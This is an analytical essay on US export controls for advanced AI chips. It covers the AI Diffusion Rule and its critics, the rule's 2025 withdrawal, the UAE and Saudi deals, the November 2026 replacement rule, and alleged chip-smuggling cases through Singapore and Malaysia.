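*The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings published ten days after the rule came out, makes this argument most fully. Quotas would make American chips scarce in about 150 countries, regardless of demand. Countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in other sources of computing power, partly through closer ties with China, and try to keep American technology out of their supply chains so that US export law no longer applied. Chipmakers elsewhere would gain customers, American companies would have less revenue to spend on faster chips, and the United States would gradually lose the lead that BIS wanted to protect.

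Brookings overstated the scarcity by describing the limits on vetted companies but leaving out the small-order exception and the ordinary country allocation. But quotas could still drive customers away before anyone reached a limit. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025) reported that customers in Tier 2 countries already worried about whether they could buy enough computing capacity later. A bank choosing a cloud company for the next ten years has reason to avoid one that may have to refuse its orders in the third year.

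Microsoft compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecommunications a decade earlier. Two members of Congress made the same comparison in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, released by the Office of Representative McCormick (2025). The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies had plenty of 5G equipment to sell but far fewer AI chips.

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the American cloud company Oracle, conceded in *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) that Chinese chips might be inferior "for now." But he argued that the quotas would bring Chinese manufacturers enough money and demand to improve them without subsidies from Beijing, and that buyers could meanwhile make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The month before the rule came out, he had gone further, saying in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) that the rule guaranteed the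 United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China.

Buyers could also reduce their dependence on the United States without turning to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. In his CSIS analysis, Barath Harithas suggested that some Tier 2 countries might together develop specialized chips for a narrow range of important industrial and commercial uses. Developers there might also build on China's open models, which required no American license to download.

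Harithas also described how the quotas could tie Tier 2 countries more closely to American companies. If the owner of a new data center in Malaysia has loans to repay and cannot get enough chips to fill the building, it will probably lease the space to an American cloud company that can. The cloud company's customers then write their software for American services and Nvidia's programming tools, which makes moving to Huawei later expensive. Harithas thought this would last only while complying with the rule cost less than switching, other suppliers' chips stayed too inefficient, and Chinese technology advanced more slowly than Washington expected.

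### Which critics had sales at stake

Most of the rule's American critics had a commercial interest in opposing it. Nvidia, whose chips were the rule's main subject, said in a January 2025 statement that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would weaken American competitiveness. It also complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers, although BIS had made an exception for many gaming chips.

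Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected the investment to put the company over the 7 percent limit on what a vetted cloud company could place in one Tier 2 country. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide that year and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, filed an objection with BIS.

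Microsoft was more selective than the others, asking BIS to drop the quotas but keep the security standards for data centers, which a company of its size could meet more easily than a small competitor. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the system of vetted companies looked designed to create "a global oligopoly" of large cloud providers. AI companies were also divided, since Anthropic supported the rule.

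The companies that predicted the rule would drive customers away had a commercial interest in opposing it, but Brookings and CSIS, which sell neither chips nor cloud services, feared the same thing. Some of the companies' figures, however, are implausible. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. According to figures that CSIS cites, the United States and the eighteen partners held more than 75 percent of the world's AI data center capacity, so American chipmakers could have lost every customer in Tier 2 and still kept most of their market. Tier 2 contained about 79 percent of the world's countries, so Glueck may have been counting countries instead of sales.

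The argument about lost revenue also depends on how many chips the companies can make. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell a chip to a buyer in Texas or Norway if a quota blocks its sale to one in Malaysia. The quotas would cut its revenue only once it had chips left over. That could well have happened before the end of 2027, but none of these critics estimated when.

### Whether Huawei could have filled the gap

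Harithas himself did not expect Huawei to replace Nvidia in the short term. He cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by the end of 2025. American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, and those chips would be much more powerful. Huawei's Ascend 910B could do 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known to the research group Epoch AI, only two used Ascend chips.

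Malaysia's data center plans show how many chips Huawei would have needed to replace Nvidia's. Developers had designed nearly half of the 3,500 megawatts of capacity planned there for 2027 around Nvidia's AI chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that half could power about 1.2 million H100s, or 24 times Malaysia's ordinary allocation. Using Huawei's Ascend chips instead would have taken about two-thirds of the projected Chinese output, even if each one had matched an H100.

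The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei still could not meet demand for its chips. It had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. US export controls had cut Huawei off from the latest South Korean and American memory chips, so it had started designing its own. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mostly to run the finished models.

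Huawei had a growing business. It had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", which link many AI chips, to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But its rotating chairman, David Wang, did not name the customers, break down the shipments or say how many chips a supernode could hold. He said 5,270 developers used Huawei's AI chip platform each month, which is a small base for a challenger to Nvidia.

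Most of the demand that Huawei was struggling to meet came from China. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reported in August that Huawei had bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 chips, about an eightieth as many. In Latin America, Huawei was only considering whether to deploy its chips, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

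Malaysia came closest to a major switch to Chinese chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported in September that the government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million project to give the country more control over its data. Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) reported that the government was looking at the Ascend 910C but had not announced a supplier. If it chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to a Ukrainian report by Dmytro Sizov (2026).

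Both projects were small enough that the quotas would not have ruled out American chips. The entire budget for Malaysia's project would have bought fewer than 20,000 H100s at the price CSIS used, well under half of the country's allocation. Allowing for Huawei's weaker chips, Egypt's order was roughly what a single buyer could have imported from Nvidia in a year under the small-order exception. Both governments were considering Huawei while BIS was not enforcing any quotas, so they must have had other reasons. Malaysia wanted control over its data, for example, and someone familiar with its discussions told reporters that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial.

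BIS never enforced the quotas, so Huawei's small exports do not show that critics were wrong about how buyers would have reacted to the quotas. The US government was also discouraging Huawei's sales by other means. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that they might need its permission to use certain Ascend chips, according to *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. In Egypt, the State Department was putting together a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to compete with Huawei's.

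There is more evidence about supply. A Malaysian company that reached the quota in 2025 or 2026 would have found Huawei short of chips, unless the Chinese government had put exports ahead of Chinese developers. The rule's defenders were right about supply, at least until late 2026. It is harder to say what would have happened in 2027, the last year of the quotas, because Huawei planned to launch two new chips that year and expected each generation to double the computing power of the one before.

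Evidence from China's market partly supports the critics. Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to the Russian site ServerNews (2026). US controls had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei took much of the business. But Chinese buyers faced an embargo and a government pressing for domestic alternatives, while Tier 2 buyers could have kept buying Nvidia's chips up to a limit. Few Tier 2 buyers had a domestic supplier like Huawei.

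Anyone can download Chinese open models, so they can spread abroad much faster than Chinese chips. But wide use of these models would be weak evidence for the critics' forecast. A Brazilian company can run a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips, so choosing a Chinese model does not mean the American chip industry loses a sale. Any spread since 2025 also took place without the quotas in force.

### A complicated rule with no prior comment

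American companies also objected to how the government made the rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The Federal Register (2025) lists 67 comments on the rule, all submitted after it took effect.

Trade associations had protested before they saw the final text. In December 2024, five of them wrote to the White House that they understood officials had classed the draft as "not economically significant". In their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they argued that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold above which officials must consult the public. The threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, so the industry's size is the wrong comparison. Still, the classification is hard to defend, because Oracle's plans for Malaysia alone were worth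 more than thirty times the threshold.

On the day BIS released the rule, six associations asked President Biden to stop issuing last-minute regulations. In their letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they complained of demands for immediate compliance. That criticism was unfair in the case of the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave companies four months to comply with most of its provisions. Their stronger argument was that the next administration would have to deal with any mistakes in rules it had not helped write.

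Export control law allowed BIS to issue the rule without prior public comment. A long public debate about quotas would have given smugglers time to stockpile chips, but so did the four months before companies had to comply. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and publish a proposal for discussion, and he did not think any AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days.

Public comment beforehand might have caught some of the contradictions in the text, such as the two clauses that both covered a Polish company's data center in Frankfurt. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that "ultimate consignee" meant the buyer's ultimate parent in the small-order exception but something else elsewhere in the export regulations. It also noted that the exception for chip manufacturing covered developing and producing chips but not repairing them, so a repair shop might have needed a license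 that a factory did not. The association warned that the small-order limit would soon be out of date because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years.

Even supporters agreed that BIS needed more resources to run such a system, and Microsoft asked the Trump administration to provide them. Instead, the administration decided to cut the bureau's budget for that fiscal year by 10.5 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

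### The quotas and the ranking as separate complaints

If BIS had given every foreign country the same allocation of 50,000 H100s, critics who feared Chinese competition would have had more to complain about, because Germany, Japan and Australia would have faced quotas too. CSIS counted nine Tier 1 partners with more than a gigawatt each of planned AI data center capacity, enough for about 700,000 H100s, and only four such countries in Tier 2. The argument that scarcity drives buyers to China is therefore an objection to quotas rather than to the ranking, which limited the damage by exempting the eighteen Tier 1 partners from them.

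The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the quotas were too uniform, since India got the same allocation as Luxembourg. A single worldwide quota would have extended that problem to Tier 1.

The ranking would also have moved some sales to other countries rather than eliminating them. CSIS expected developers to shift projects from Southeast Asia to Tier 1 countries, especially Australia. Nvidia would have sold the chips in either place, but Oracle had more to lose because it had built its strategy around Malaysia.

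Other complaints concerned the ranking itself. Glueck saw no standard behind the tiers and mocked the placement of Israel alongside Yemen. He also wrote that a leaked draft had favored twenty countries, and that Switzerland and Poland had dropped off the list in the two weeks before publication. If so, officials never explained why they removed the two countries.

The table separates the two complaints.

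| Critic | Sales at stake | Complaint about quotas or limits | Complaint about ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | The government would be rigging the market | None specific |
| Glueck (Oracle) | Cloud services | Demand would move to Chinese suppliers | The tiers follow no clear standard |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | Customers would doubt future supply | Second-tier status weakens partners' confidence |
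| Semiconductor Industry Association | Members' chips | Buyers would choose non-American technology | BIS should have used its existing country groups |
| Brookings | None | Scarcity would push countries toward other suppliers | Little beyond the limits themselves |
| CSIS | None | The allocations would shrink as chips improved | A permanent lower rank breeds resentment |

In an April 2025 letter, Republican senators called Israel's exclusion from the top tier inexplicable, according to Capitol Releases. They also warned that Tier 2 buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, according to *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, from Senator Wicker's office. BIS could have resolved the first complaint by moving Israel to the top tier, but the second would have remained for every country still under a quota.

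The same is true of the Semiconductor Industry Association's proposal to return to the older country groups. The association cited A:5 and A:6 as lists of low-risk countries, and using them would have helped Poland, India, Israel and Singapore. Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies are in neither group, so some of the fastest-growing markets would still have faced quotas if BIS had kept them.

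Harithas made the strongest argument that the ranking could hurt the United States even if the quotas were generous. Few Tier 2 countries had a realistic chance of building a leading AI industry, but he thought they would resent being told they were not allowed to try. They had also just seen export controls aimed at China extended to them, and might start reducing their dependence on American technology in case Washington tightened the limits again. Reducing that dependence would take years, so evidence from 2025 and 2026 can hardly test his argument.

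To solve this, he proposed adding a "Tier 2A" for countries that had large AI data centers under way and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get bigger allocations and faster vetting, and the US government would publish clear requirements for moving up.

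## The withdrawal, and trust granted by deal and by company

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In its press release, the department said the rule would have "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by giving them second-tier status. Poland and the Baltic states had been making that complaint since January. According to GAO, the department also gave two other reasons in the release. It called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation.

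Only the diplomatic reason for the withdrawal concerned the ranking, and BIS could have addressed it by moving Poland, Israel and a few dozen other countries into Tier 1. The department instead withdrew the whole rule, including the quotas, the control on model weights and the new terms for vetted data centers. Most allied governments had said much less about those parts than about the ranking.

The department promised a replacement. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation, quotes the plan, under which BIS would rescind "portions" of the rule and write a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI abroad. The White House office that reviews regulations received a text on 26 February 2026. But according to its summary, the rule BIS issued in November consisted of new restrictions and a repeal, with no general framework for deciding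 whom to trust. In the meantime, the administration had been making that decision separately for each government, and sometimes for each company.

### A license requirement that BIS mostly ignored

A press release cannot amend a federal regulation, so the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips stayed in the text. A supplier sending 5,000 H100s to an unvetted company in Warsaw still formally needed a license, even though BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

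BIS was still enforcing the part that dated from 2023, which covered the older country groups of concern and companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026 and again in a July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates. For 18 months, officials applied an older ranking of countries than the one in the regulations.

According to Crowell & Moring, the May 2026 guidance ended the confusion over whether the headquarters test still covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. It puts the possible gap at 18 months, which is too long because the guidance came little more than a year after the press release. BIS maintained that the test had applied continuously since November 2023. Still, a seller who took the press release literally could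 have concluded otherwise, and BIS did not correct that reading for a year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the department's announcement counted as a rule that Congress had a right to review. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and to GAO before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. Commerce answered that it had nothing final to send because its press release was only the first step toward a repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was not final, but found that the order to stop enforcing was. In an earlier case, GAO had excused an agency that published draft guidance and asked for comments, because that agency had not yet decided what to do. Commerce had asked for no comments on its order and had already made its decision. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that Congress should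 have received the non-enforcement policy as a rule in its own right. BIS was still following the policy two months later.

### The case for deals

Supporters of negotiated trust can argue that Tier 2 governments had to guess what to change, while in a negotiation American officials have to tell the other side what they want. G42, the Emirati AI company, had accepted American terms before the rule.

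Approving companies by name also avoids a weakness of the headquarters test, which judged a firm by a government that might not control it. Officials can examine a firm's owners, customers and record, then approve it without approving other firms from the same country. If the firm misbehaves, they can remove it from the list without offending the country.

Another advantage of deals is that negotiators can fit the number of chips to the project, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule gave India and Malta the same allocation. This approach may not require dozens of simultaneous negotiations, which the Carnegie Endowment had argued the State and Commerce Departments could not handle. CSIS counted only four Tier 2 countries with more than a gigawatt of planned AI data center capacity. Estonia and Portugal might never need a deal, because neither was buying enough chips to cause concern.

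The deals themselves are a fair test of this case, and the one with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went furthest.

### What the Emirates and Saudi Arabia got

The United States and the UAE made a technology agreement in May 2025, the month the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the White House, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and to align its national security rules more closely with American ones. Press reports said the preliminary terms would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would ordinarily have limited unvetted buyers in the UAE to 50,000 H100s in total over three years.

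Fourteen months later, in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS took the UAE off two lists of concern, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology, and added it to A:5, the list of favored partners. The UAE is an unusual member because the official table shows it in none of the four export-control regimes to which nearly every Tier 1 partner belonged. BIS pointed instead to military cooperation against Iran, an Emirati system for controlling strategic goods, and an American export control officer stationed in the country. It also mentioned more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

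Entry into A:5 would have freed every company in the UAE from the license requirement for advanced chips, because BIS was not enforcing that requirement for A:5 countries. BIS prevented this by making the UAE an exception. Suppliers may ship without a license only if the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list, which covers:

- UAE government agencies, but not companies the government owns
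- two AI companies based in the UAE, which must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status
- certain AI companies headquartered in the United States, and their Emirati subsidiaries

Any other firm needs a license, as before. It can ask to join the list, and BIS will weigh American security and foreign policy interests, the firm's ability to comply, and its record. A company in Dubai that BIS has not approved therefore has no easier access to an H100, even though the US favors the UAE.

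The deadline for the two Emirati companies suggests that BIS's trust depends partly on a company's nationality. Their data centers, staff and local police would be the same on 7 April as on 5 April, but the nationality of the company would change. That may matter because an American court can more easily reach an American owner.

Saudi Arabia got chips without a change of rank. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. That same week, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised his country's promised investment in the United States to nearly $1 trillion. The department also approved the same number of chips for G42, and made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip had only the 36,000 TPP of the older B200,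 either approval would provide the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. When BIS promoted the UAE eight months later, it did not say what Saudi Arabia would have to do to be promoted too.

These two cases support part of the argument for deals, because the quantities were far larger than the quotas and BIS could favor a government without trusting every firm under it. The cases are less encouraging about speed, since one friendly, wealthy country with an American officer already there waited 14 months for its new status.

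### Five new names

BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule. The new rule ran to 132 pages and came without prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) linked the timing to President Trump's departure for a meeting with Xi Jinping and to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

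The withdrawal rule removed nearly everything introduced in January 2025, including the country allocations and the control on closed model weights. BIS also put the 2023 license requirements back into law, though it had never stopped enforcing them.

Suppliers now also need a license to send advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all formerly in Tier 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the danger of diversion there as "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. There is a smuggling record behind the list, but the two descriptions set different standards. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

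The new requirement is in one way stricter than the old quotas. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a university in Kuala Lumpur could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS abolished that exception, so the university's supplier now needs a license to export even a hundred. But Malaysia no longer faces a national ceiling after which BIS would refuse further orders.

If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier can ship to any of the five countries without a license and only has to report to BIS. The 7 percent limit that had threatened Oracle's plans in Malaysia is also gone.

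A German or Japanese cloud company gets no such treatment, although it could once have applied for universal status, as American companies could. In these five countries, the headquarters test now favors only American companies, so a German company building in the same country as Oracle must get a license for its chips.

### Chips rented to Chinese companies

The other new control applies to data centers in any country. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries, including China, a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single Tier 2 buyer import each year without a license.

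The limit is also low compared with what frontier training requires. At their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights. But BIS also wanted to restrict running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips at a time than training them.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as one. Four linked sites that each rented 200 H100s to Chinese customers would together exceed the limit. The control also applies after the chips are delivered. A data center owner in Frankfurt who bought chips for German customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company would need a license for the change of use.

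BIS reviews applications for these rentals case by case rather than banning them, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

This control narrows BIS's old position that renting out computing power is not an export, which BIS had reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Whether it applies depends on the customer's home country rather than on any judgment about the host government, so it treats a data center in a former Tier 1 country the same as one in Malaysia.

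### How the five governments responded

The Southeast Asian governments responded less angrily than Poland had in January 2025. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her government was "prepared" and would look more closely at data centers, because it did not want to become a hub for goods passing to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

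In a joint statement that AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) summarizes, two Singapore ministries called the country a trusted business hub and said they did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. They were also discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access for Singapore companies". Singapore was asking for the kind of status the UAE had, in which approved firms are exempt from a restriction on their country.

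Malaysia had the most to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. On 18 November, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US AI chip rules. He also said that nobody had yet given Malaysia evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants, and that he could not "simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia then told the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to deal with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that the US had blacklisted on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

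This is some evidence that pressure on a country makes its government act, though Malaysia was already checking customs records before BIS announced the rule. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. "So, we proposed (to the US): give us a list," Johari told parliament. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), such a list would let officials track shipments in a public registry.

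Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set limits on his government's cooperation the same day. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said Malaysia could accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept rules that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Both points concern chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule covers chips shipped to Malaysia or transferred within it, so he was describing a wider negotiation. On 6 December, he called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He had agreed with Singapore's prime minister to work together on the problem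 and wanted the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, to take a common position. Separate deals appeal to Washington partly because each partner bargains alone, and governments that negotiated as a bloc would remove that advantage.

### Whether trust was for sale

The most obvious objection to the new approach is that it rewards money. BIS listed Emirati investment among its reasons for promoting the UAE, but officials can't judge from investment whether a chip will stay where the buyer says it will. In the same rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and gave no reason specific to MGX. The company was one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture in the United States. In 2025, it had also paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency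 from a company partly owned by the Trump family. This does not show that MGX bought its place in the rule, but by not explaining why it favored MGX, BIS leaves people to suspect that it did.

One reasonable defense of this approach is that a country with $1 trillion in the United States has a great deal to lose by cheating. But the approach also gives a careful country without a sovereign wealth fund less to bargain with than a careless country that has one.

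Since the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, BIS has explained slightly more about its choice of countries but less about how companies can qualify. Under the rule, it gave no reasons for a country's tier but told data center companies exactly how to qualify, including requirements for windows. Anyone can now look up which firms BIS has approved in the UAE, but BIS tells applicants only that it will consider American interests and the firm's compliance. BIS gave a one-phrase explanation for the five new countries, whereas it never explained Poland's tier. Its summary describes how the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list, but not how a country can leave it.

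The new arrangements also treat similar countries very differently. Israel and Singapore are both in Country Group A:6, yet only Singapore's companies need licenses for advanced chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its license review for some chips going to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register are strict, including a cap on total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Yet in the same year that it eased review for Chinese buyers, BIS first required a license for a Brazilian company to get an H200.

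Finally, BIS gave up the worldwide license requirement that the old rule's defenders had valued most as a way to keep up with smugglers. BIS now names five countries and is again adding others after trouble appears there. A front company in Manila or Mexico City can order advanced chips without a license until the Secretary adds its country to the list or a supplier becomes suspicious. The control on rented computing power covers every country, but it does not stop a buyer from smuggling the chips themselves.

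### One list or several

The table compares the AI Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it, with the position at the end of 2026.

| Buyer of advanced chips | AI Diffusion Rule | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No license, any number | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | 1,700 H100s a year without a license, then quota or vetting | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Same as the Polish company | License |
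| German company in Malaysia | Up to 7 percent of its total if vetted | License |
| American company in Malaysia | Up to 7 percent of its total if vetted | No license, but the supplier reports |
| Approved Emirati company in the UAE | Same as the Polish company | No license |
| Other Emirati company in the UAE | Same as the Polish company | License |
| Chinese subsidiary in Japan | License, with a presumption of denial | License |

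The biggest change is that BIS now allows free trade by default and lists the suspect countries it restricts, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for every country that hadn't earned an exemption. Based on the country groups of late 2024, about 50 countries are listed: the 23 under embargo, 22 others that had needed licenses since 2023, and the five new ones. That leaves about 125 former Tier 2 countries, including Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland, where a local company can buy any number of chips unless its parent or customers bring it under another restriction. For their governments, this removes the second tier and resolves the diplomatic complaint of May 2025.

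For everyone else, BIS replaced one list with several. An exporter must check the embargo list, the older groups of concern, the five names from November, the approved firms in the UAE, and the headquarters of both the buyer and any large customer renting its chips. Some of these lists name companies, which is a real step away from judging whole countries. But BIS uses the company lists to make exceptions for countries it has already marked as risky, so it still has to rank countries first. It also warned in November that it might respond to governments that tolerate evasion by "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime", which is possible only if countries are still graded.

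## Whether a country's rank matched the risk of diversion

BIS described the eighteen Tier 1 partners as low-risk destinations. If that was right, chips sold in Germany or Japan should have been diverted less often than chips sold in Singapore or Brazil. If they weren't, the ranking mostly reflected how friendly each country was with the United States.

Diversion cases from late 2023 to late 2026 can help test whether a country's rank matched its risk. BIS never enforced the worldwide license requirement, so suppliers could in practice ship advanced chips without a license to every Tier 1 country and most Tier 2 countries. Smugglers therefore had no reason under US law to prefer Singapore to South Korea or the Netherlands, and any clear pattern in where the cases arose must have another cause.

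### Where the alleged smuggling took place

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects public allegations from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips. Many were newer models, so their combined computing power equals that of about 282,000 H100s. Two unproven cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

The larger case began in the United States. Prosecutors accuse several employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth arrived, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying at least half of the total. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1", and Epoch AI does not give the buyer's country, so the largest case cannot be assigned to a foreign tier using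 Epoch AI's figures.

The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 could have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not visit, so they can't all be counted as smuggled. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

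Official inquiries into Megaspeed have not settled the matter. In The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the US government says it inspected the company with Singaporean officers in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found too little evidence that the former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

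BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, sent chips on to other countries.

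In a separate set of cases, Singapore's prosecutors have charged executives of the Aperia Group with fraud (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li Ming, who controlled another firm, faces similar charges. Preliminary investigations showed that the servers went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. The fraud charges are about lying to suppliers, so a conviction would not establish that the chips reached China.

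In November 2026, police charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two more companies had bought from an Aperia firm, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Servers for AI work commonly hold eight chips each, which would make about 7,300 chips in total.

Three smaller cases also began in the United States. The figure for Hao Global, a Texas company, comes from a plea deal, so it is the most reliable of the group. In 2025, the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company that had shipped goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. It also charged four people in a case involving Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly sent chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

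| Case | Places named | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | United States; buyer known only as Company-1 | 80,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | Singapore and Malaysia (Tier 2) | Up to 50,000 | Under investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia Group | Singapore and Malaysia (Tier 2) | 10,000 | Fraud charges |
| Li Ming | Singapore and Malaysia (Tier 2) | 5,600 | Fraud charges |
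| Hao Global | United States | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions | United States; Singapore and Malaysia (Tier 2) | 1,600 | Charged in 2025 |
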